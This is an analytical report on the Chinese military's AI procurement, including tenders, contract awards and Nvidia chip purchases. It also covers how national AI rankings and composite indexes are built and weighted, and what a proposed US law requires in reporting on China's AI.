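*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three stages. Mechanization added modern machinery, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI and related technologies. The PLA is now working on the last two at once. RAND (2026) calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi Jinping, tied to the goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

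The PLA treats information as the decisive element of modern war. One of its main concepts, "system destruction warfare", calls for paralysing an opponent by striking the points its forces depend on to work together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. Another, "multi-domain precision warfare", calls for using AI to help find and strike those weak points. Much of what the PLA wants AI to do is therefore to sort through sensor data faster than people can.

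The PLA wants AI for weapons, command and control, logistics and "kill chains" (the steps from detecting a target to attacking it), according to the USCC's November 2026 annual report to Congress, as described in *Chip Nvidia, l'esercito cinese li cerca per le armi IA* (2026) by the Italian news agency AGI. The uses listed in the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military include unmanned systems, intelligence, help with decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

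The PLA wants to use AI in command partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement. They hope that decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest options, will make up for its shortcomings.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the AI Plus opinions, collected more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out requests related to AI, then read a large subset by hand. Their definition of AI was broad enough to include virtual reality, data collection and autonomous vehicles, so the total is not a count of AI systems. They did not count the requests by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks.

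Individual requests were often very specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to predict the course of political events from news and other public sources. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA showed a strong interest in detecting ships and submarines, where it sees an American advantage. It also asked for a library of fake video, audio and images drawing on material in at least ten languages.

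Most of the budgets were small, many of the deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is experimenting, and that it publishes such detailed notices partly to attract commercial firms that have not worked for it before. The evidence is therefore skewed towards things commercial firms can make, and it excludes classified projects.

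The count may also include work that involves no AI. In requests about space, the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, or whether "target" meant something to attack or something to detect, and they included these unclear cases. Other researchers would find it hard to check these choices, because the notices are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually.

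Large language models appear in more recent notices. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify all of these tenders, but it found in its own search that organisations affiliated with the PLA wanted Huawei's chips and were using them.

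McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives examples of what Chinese military units want from AI models. One request from August 2025 was for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training ground that used DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". The requests include both office work that a civilian ministry might also want and uses that are plainly for combat.

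### Who wins the contracts

An award notice is better evidence than a request, because the PLA has at least chosen a supplier. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners, and studied in detail the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

Of these 338 suppliers, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. They made up nearly three-quarters of the group but received only about a quarter of the money in contracts with published prices.

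| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The old defence companies therefore still receive most of the money. The most successful of the newer vendors was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for decision support. Its owners included executives of iFlytek, a well-known voice-recognition company. Some other vendors probably have state ties that they do not disclose.

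The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The paper gives 16 percent, which does not match its own counts. The researchers could not compare full years because they lacked some contracts from early 2023.

The 2,090 contracts with published prices were worth $535.5 million in total, or about $256,000 each on average. Outside estimates put China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. Even at a low figure of $250 billion a year, the PLA spent more than 900 times as much overall in those two years. Either AI is a tiny part of its budget or, more likely, most of its AI spending is in classified contracts and large weapons programmes.

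The PLA can publish several notices for one purchase, such as an early statement of intent followed by an open tender, and it may not publish the award. The share of requests that succeed therefore cannot be calculated by dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests, which gives about a third.

### Nvidia chips in procurement records

Some units ask for American chips by name. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) is a study for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular model of AI chip.

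According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Nvidia's A100 chip appears in 177 PLA procurement records. The US barred its export to China in October 2022. The A800, a version that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year, appears in 70 records, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. In the largest contract, worth about $55 million, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 computers.

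The records also contain evidence that export controls hindered procurement. Some tenders failed, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's cyber force, had to revise and reissue some of its requests. Costello told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026) that the military took about a year to adapt. Buyers lowered their requirements, went through shell companies, or rented computing time from commercial data centres.

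Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested. He also said that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had said that the PLA could not rely on American chips for security reasons.

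In many of the notices, units asked for Nvidia chips anyway, which is strong evidence against Huang's argument as a description of what units do. Rizzo's point about numbers is better. If each of the 474 computers in the largest contract held eight AI chips, as is common, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips, or 4 percent of 100,000.

Most military tasks do not require training a frontier model. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to help model electromagnetic and infrared signals, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up about 140 gigabytes and would fit on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Password cracking needs even less coordination between chips. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four servers with A100s and specified that they had to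 run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

Small jobs like these could probably also run on Huawei's chips. Units may prefer Nvidia because their software already runs on its chips. The requests therefore show a preference for Nvidia but not dependence on it, though the PLA would need time and money to switch.

At least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked buyers on an American blacklist, according to The Wire China. This evidence is looser because the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

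### From a purchase request to a working capability

A unit that publishes a request still has to choose a supplier, receive the product, connect it to its sensors and weapons, and train people to use it. Commanders then have to trust it in an operation. There is much less public evidence about the steps after the contract than about those before it.

WireScreen's records include cases in which suppliers agreed to provide Nvidia chips, but they do not document final delivery. Costello nevertheless said the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA. Many of the chips probably arrived, because units kept buying from the same network for years, but some tenders failed, so not every request should be counted as a delivery.

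The best-documented case of a private company's product reaching military use is the TB-001 drone. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold it to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete military system. The flights show that the drone works, but they are not evidence of advanced AI on board, because people can fly such an aircraft remotely.

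Integration is difficult for any military because ships, aircraft and satellites often use different hardware and message formats. The PLA was still asking companies for ways to move data between such systems in 2023 and 2024. Chinese hospitals found installing DeepSeek much easier than connecting it to their records. An army also has to connect AI to its existing systems, and has to do so while an enemy tries to jam its networks.

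Little is known about training. Probasco and colleagues left most training-related requests for later research. One of the award notices is for a contract of about $222,000 for a system to practise flying drones in simulation. Beijing Magicode, a supplier, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games. Neither example shows how many soldiers have trained with AI or how well they use it.

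Outside observers can learn little about the PLA's AI from its parades and exercises. In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, as The Decoder reported. Spectators could not judge how much these machines can do without an operator. During 2024 the PLA also practised striking targets at sea and on land and blocking access to ports, according to the Pentagon passages in Small Wars Journal. To learn about AI from such an exercise, an observer would need to know which decisions software had made or influenced, and whether those decisions were good.

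The purge of senior officers adds to the uncertainty. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals among the Pentagon's main disclosures. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by April 2026 the purge had reached national-level leaders and operational commanders, but that China's rapid military build-up was continuing.

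New commanders can continue missile production more easily than they can continue a change in how officers make decisions. An AI project may stall if the general who sponsored it disappears, and frightened officers may be slow to report that a system does not work. But leaders who trust their officers even less may want decision-support software more. No study has yet measured any of these effects on military AI.

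### How confidently each body words its judgement

The Pentagon's report on China's military mostly describes China's beliefs and investment. It says that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces "fully integrate" AI and other technologies, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, and that China continued to invest in military AI in 2024. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, goes further in its summary of the same report, *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). It refers to the PLA's increasing "reliance" on AI, which implies that the systems are already in use.

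The verbs also vary among those who study procurement, sometimes within the same research team.

| Source | Evidence | Strongest wording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, December 2025 | Government assessment | China "continued to invest" | Investment is not performance |
| Probasco and colleagues, February 2026 | Over 9,000 requests | The PLA is "experimenting broadly" | Adoption unknown |
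| McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026 | Procurement documents | The PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models | Scale of use unknown |
| WireScreen, June 2026 | Over 3,800 records | The PLA "has been acquiring" Nvidia chips | No record of final delivery |
| USCC, November 2026 | Annual report to Congress | The PLA is seeking Nvidia chips | Seeking is not obtaining |

The evidence best supports describing China's armed forces as "experimenting broadly" with AI. McFaul and Bresnick's phrase "actively adopting" is stronger than their documents support, and they write that they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption. They may have used firmer language because they were arguing for tighter chip controls while Congress was debating them.

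In 2026 the USCC judged that the PLA wants Nvidia's chips for intelligentized warfare and that China is trying to get around American controls to obtain them, according to AGI. A year earlier, Fox News summarised the commission as saying that "artificial intelligence-driven warfare systems" were helping to transform the PLA, wording that suggests such systems were already in use. Both accounts are journalists' summaries, so the difference between them may not reflect a change in the commission's view.

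### Whether civilian use helps the military

China has tried for decades to make civilian technology useful to its armed forces. Under Xi this policy, called military-civil fusion, includes opening defence contracts to more private firms. The contract data suggest that such firms now take part in defence work, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is the reason. China's commercial technology sector grew greatly over the same period, so the armed forces would have had more suppliers to choose from even without the policy.

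There is good evidence that the PLA wants products from civilian companies. Its notices name DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms as well as DeepSeek's models. Open-weight models are especially convenient for a military because it can use them without the developer knowing. Civilian universities also contribute, including Tsinghua, which won seven AI-related contracts, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

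These examples show that the PLA can benefit from what civilian companies and universities make, but not that it benefits from how many civilians use AI. The PLA could still download the same DeepSeek model if DeepSeek had half as many users. Wide use might help the PLA indirectly by helping to fund better models, training more engineers and giving recruits experience with AI tools, but none of the procurement studies tests this.

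Jeffrey Ding's warning that an army can be first to field a system but slow to spread it through its units also applies to the PLA. Officers who use chatbots at home may still have to work with incompatible networks, secret data they cannot share, and commanders who do not trust the software. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that having leading AI companies does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that the fastest military will win the AI race, regardless of who has the best model. If so, the number of civilian users matters less than how quickly each military can buy, connect and test its own systems.

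Civilian demand could even be a disadvantage for the armed forces while advanced chips are scarce. A naval laboratory cannot use a chip that is being used to answer shoppers' questions in an Alibaba data centre, unless the state orders the company to share it or the laboratory rents time on it.

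## National rankings and what a full assessment would measure

Several organisations give each country a single AI score by combining dozens of measures into a composite index. China usually comes second to the United States in the indexes that focus on AI itself. Its score ranges from less than half to more than three-quarters of the American score, depending on what the researchers count.

### How a composite index works

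The researchers who build an index first choose indicators, such as the number of patents or the amount of private investment. These come in different units, so the researchers convert each one to a common scale. Stanford University uses min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then weight the scaled scores and average them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the formula Stanford used at the time. In simplified form it is:

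index score = sum of (group weight × indicator weight × scaled score) ÷ *N*

The groups are sets of related indicators, such as those on research, and *N* is the number of indicators for which a country has data that year.

A country's scaled score depends partly on what other countries do. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that private AI investment in 2024 was $9.3 billion in China and $109.1 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 2025 figures of $12.4 billion and $285.9 billion. If the lowest country had almost no investment, China's scaled score would have fallen from 8.5 to 4.3, even though its investment grew by a third.

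### What the main indexes count

Stanford's yearly AI Index report contains many figures on each country but no overall score, which the same team publishes in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. It sorts 42 indicators into eight groups: research, economy, infrastructure, education, diversity, responsible AI, public opinion, and policy and governance.

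They also compare their tool with four others, three of which give each country an overall score. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers the conditions that help a country adopt AI, such as digital networks and skilled workers. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Tortoise Media, a British news company, created the Global AI Index, which covers investment, innovation and the use of AI. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) and Peking University published a Chinese index in July 2026.

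| Index | Countries | Indicators | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 36 | 42 | Second (2024 data) |
| ISTIC and Peking University | 46 | 41 | Second (2025 data) |
| Tortoise | 83 | 122 | Second (2024 edition) |
| IMF | 174 | 29 | About a sixth below the American score |
| Oxford Insights | 193 | 39 | Outside the top ten (2024 edition) |

China's lowest rankings come from the two indexes that cover the most countries and focus on readiness. These indexes reward well-run public services, good digital networks and a skilled population, which many small rich countries have. They are better at showing where AI could spread easily than where it has spread, a weakness shared by the pre-ChatGPT indicators Jeffrey Ding used to argue that China has a diffusion deficit.

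The Critical Technology Tracker, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries separately in each technology, mainly by their share of the most highly cited research papers. It does not combine the results into one score. In the August 2024 update, China led in 57 of 64 technologies. This is evidence of strong research in many fields, most of them outside AI, but the tracker does not measure products or use.

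Fattorini and colleagues criticise rival indexes for including measures that are not specific to AI, such as total public spending on research. Their own indicators are more specific, but some are only loosely related to national AI capacity. A country can gain points when its legislature passes laws on AI or mentions it more often. For responsible AI, the team counts conference papers, and gives this category a lower weight because there is little data.

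In the 2025 edition of the Vibrancy Tool, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) used data only up to 2024. The ranking therefore leaves out everything after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, including the jump in Chinese AI users and the AI Plus initiative. Stanford planned to add newer results by the end of 2026.

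Dividing scores by population changes the ranking. Aigazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* reports that Luxembourg (46.84) and Singapore (43.72) ranked above the United States (27.29) on Stanford's per-person scores. Totals better indicate how much AI a country could use in a war or trade dispute, while per-person scores better indicate how far AI activity reaches into its society. However, a few companies can raise the per-person score of a country as small as Luxembourg.

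### The Chinese index

*《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that ISTIC's index ranks the United States first with 78.44 points, well ahead of China's 60.49, even though ISTIC belongs to China's science ministry and might be expected to favor China. The United States has ranked first in all seven editions.

ISTIC's score for the United States is almost the same as Stanford's, but its score for China is about 24 points higher. ISTIC's newer data explain little of this, because for 2024, the year Stanford's edition covers, ISTIC's gap between the two countries was 19.96 points and Stanford's was 41.65. Most of the difference must come from the choice of indicators, the scaling or the weights. China came second in all five of ISTIC's groups of indicators, one of which is international cooperation and exchange.

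ISTIC found that the gap shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025. At that pace, China would need about nine more years to close it. China improved most on measures such as AI patents per person, high-impact models and activity in open-source projects. Li Xiuquan, who heads the institute's research centre on key technologies, said China remained behind in original research and high-performance computing, and that the gap in venture capital had widened.

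Huang Qi, the institute's Communist Party secretary, also said that leading Chinese models were on average 30.4 percent more efficient than American ones. The institute measures efficiency by dividing a model's score on an intelligence index by the compute used to train it. That ratio favours smaller models, because doubling the compute rarely doubles the score. Suppose an American model scores 60 after training on 100 units of compute, and a Chinese model scores 47 after training on 60. The Chinese model is about 31 percent more efficient by this measure, but its developer might have got the same ratio simply by training a smaller model.

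### How weights decide the order

Three of Stanford's figures, for patents, private investment and notable models, are enough to rank either country first. Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or attracted many citations. In the table, the leader on each measure scores 100 and a country with none would score 0.

| Measure | United States | China | US score | China's score |
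|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI patents granted in 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 16 | 100 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 100 | 4 |
| **Average with equal weights** | | | **72** | **55** |
| **Average with patents counted twice** | | | **58** | **66** |

With equal weights, the United States leads by 17 points:

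United States: (16 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 72

China: (100 + 60 + 4) ÷ 3 = 55

Counting patents twice puts China ahead by 8:

United States: (2 × 16 + 100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 58

China: (2 × 100 + 60 + 4) ÷ 4 = 66

If the other two measures keep equal weights, the order changes once patents make up about 45 percent of the total. The right weight depends on what the reader wants to know, so it cannot be calculated. The default weights in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reflect its team's judgement of what matters, and visitors can change them. Someone who agrees with David Feith that compute is decisive would give it most of the weight. Someone who agrees with Ngor Luong would want an indicator for models that improve with factory data, and changing the weights cannot add a missing indicator.

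Missing data can affect a ranking as much as weights do. If China's investment figure were unavailable, Stanford's 2021 formula would average only the other two measures, and China would score 80 and overtake the United States. When the figure is included, the investment measure is unfair to China because it leaves out state investment funds.

The ranking in a real index is harder to overturn than the one in this example, because each of the 40 or so indicators has a small share of the weight. Moderate changes to the weights would probably not remove a lead as large as the 42 points in Stanford's 2025 edition, but they could easily change the size of the lead or reorder countries with similar scores.

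### Patents and papers

Chinese applicants received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024, roughly six times as many as American applicants. China also leads per person, with 7.0 patents per 100,000 people compared with 4.7 in the United States. But Chinese subsidies have rewarded firms for applying for patents, so the count partly measures how firms responded to the subsidies.

Forward citations, the references that later patents make to a patent, are a common test of its influence. American patents drew 51.9 percent of forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents drew 29.8 percent, according to Stanford HAI. If these shares replace the patent counts in the three-measure example, the United States leads on every measure, so no choice of weights can put China first. With equal weights, the United States scores 100 and China scores 41.

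The citation shares probably exaggerate the difference in quality. Older patents have had longer to collect citations, and the American share of grants peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015, when China's was far smaller than it is now. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country. American applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know of, which adds citations to American patents in particular.

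Stanford's analysis of the time to a patent's first citation accounts better for patent age. Ten years after publication, about 19 percent of American AI patents had not been cited, compared with 44 percent of Chinese ones. National citation habits also affect this result, but it is reasonable evidence that a larger share of Chinese patents had little influence. The influential Chinese patents also mattered outside China, since American filings frequently cite Chinese patents.

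Research papers show a similar contrast between volume and influence, although China is closer to the United States at the top.

| Measure of AI research | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Share of citations, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |

China published more than twice as many papers as the United States in 2024 but had slightly fewer among the 100 most cited. That gap shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. Papers with authors from both countries count toward both totals.

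The shares of publications are uncertain because Stanford could not assign a country to 39 percent of the 2024 papers. That proportion rose sharply, which Stanford attributes mainly to changes in the database. Some of the three-point fall in the American share that year may therefore be an artefact. Stanford also counts only papers in English, which leaves out research that Chinese scientists publish in Chinese.

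Stanford's count of software projects has a similar bias because it leaves out Chinese sites such as Gitee, which many Chinese developers use instead of GitHub. On GitHub, 11.0 percent of AI projects with at least ten "stars" (user endorsements) come from China and 31.7 percent from the United States.

Even the count of notable models, which seems closest to measuring capability, involves a good deal of judgement. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and does not claim to list them all. The 2025 list included 19 models from OpenAI and 11 from Alibaba. A company can raise its country's total by releasing several versions of one system, and a model that leads the world for six months adds no more to that total than any other.

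### The China AI Power Report Act

Two American senators want their government to collect much of what the indexes leave out. Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the China AI Power Report Act on 7 August 2026. It would require the secretaries of commerce and state to report to Congress on China's AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law, then every year for three years.

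The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The American Institute of Physics' page *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), by 47 votes to none in January 2026, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The earlier bill's sponsor, James Moylan, also proposed adding the reporting requirement to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Both bills will lapse if Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027.

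The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* sets out 16 assessments. The first five concern chips, chip factories, chipmaking machines and the software that engineers use to design chips. Officials would have to report how many AI chips each Chinese designer made, and what share of the chips at each factory work. Later items include:

- the total compute in China, with details of the five organisations that have the most
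- the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the share of China's total that comes from diverted American chips
- the number of tokens that each leading model processes worldwide, and on whose chips
- the use of each model in the armed forces, surveillance, government, business, education, health care and infrastructure
- the total that national, provincial and city governments spend on AI
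- the number of humanoid robots at work, and whether they run on AI, on fixed instructions or by remote control

This is a fair guide to what legislators think they do not know, but the government may already know some of it. The bill directs officials to draw on existing intelligence work, so its purpose may partly be to get that work to Congress. Only three subjects have to be made public: how many AI chips leading Chinese companies made in the past year, how many they will probably make in the next, and how far Chinese AI technology has spread abroad. Total compute, chip yields and use by sector could all go into a classified annex.

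### What public data could supply

Public sources already cover a few of the bill's items well and others hardly at all.

| Item | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size and ability of open-weight models | The models themselves, and independent tests | Very little |
| AI chips produced | Estimates for Huawei that differ up to fourfold | Factory and sales records |
| Chip yields | Analysts' estimates | Measured yields at each factory |
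| Total compute | Estimates of about a tenth of the world's | A full list of private clusters, and how busy they are |
| Tokens by model | National totals and some company figures | Use on customers' own machines |
| Use by sector | Surveys and official percentages | A common definition of use |
| Government funding | Plans, budgets and estimates for investment funds | A total without double counting |

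Open-weight models are the easiest to assess, because outsiders can test them directly. Training compute is harder, but developers sometimes publish enough to estimate it. For example, DeepSeek reported that the full training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, although outsiders cannot easily check this figure.

Chip yields are the hardest to measure from outside, because chipmakers have commercial reasons to hide them and, in China, political ones too. Satellite pictures can show that a factory has grown, but not what share of its chips work. Total compute is easier to measure, but only in part. Prabhakar and colleagues note that public sources rarely list all of a country's private clusters or show how heavily their owners use them, so they report the facilities they can document and do not present these as national totals.

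Nobody can count all the tokens that an open-weight model processes. Alibaba knows how many tokens Qwen processes in Alibaba's own data centres, but not how many it processes in a factory that downloaded the model. The American government would have the same problem, so its figure would be most complete for closed models and least complete for the small industrial models in Luong's physical loop.

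AI use by sector is the easiest gap for China to close with public data. MIIT could publish the definition behind its figure for larger manufacturers, along with results for each industry and for earlier years. CNNIC could ask the workers it already telephones how many hours a week they use AI and for which tasks. Neither step would require companies to reveal technical secrets.

A full assessment would also measure whether AI has made the organisations that use it more productive, which the bill does not call for. The bill calls for information on how widely each model is used, which would at best show adoption and the range of uses. To measure depth and results, officials would need to follow the same firms over several years and record which tasks they gave to AI, how often staff corrected its work, and what happened to output and costs. The bill also requires comparisons with the United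 States where possible. Comparing depth of use would mean collecting much of the same information from American firms.
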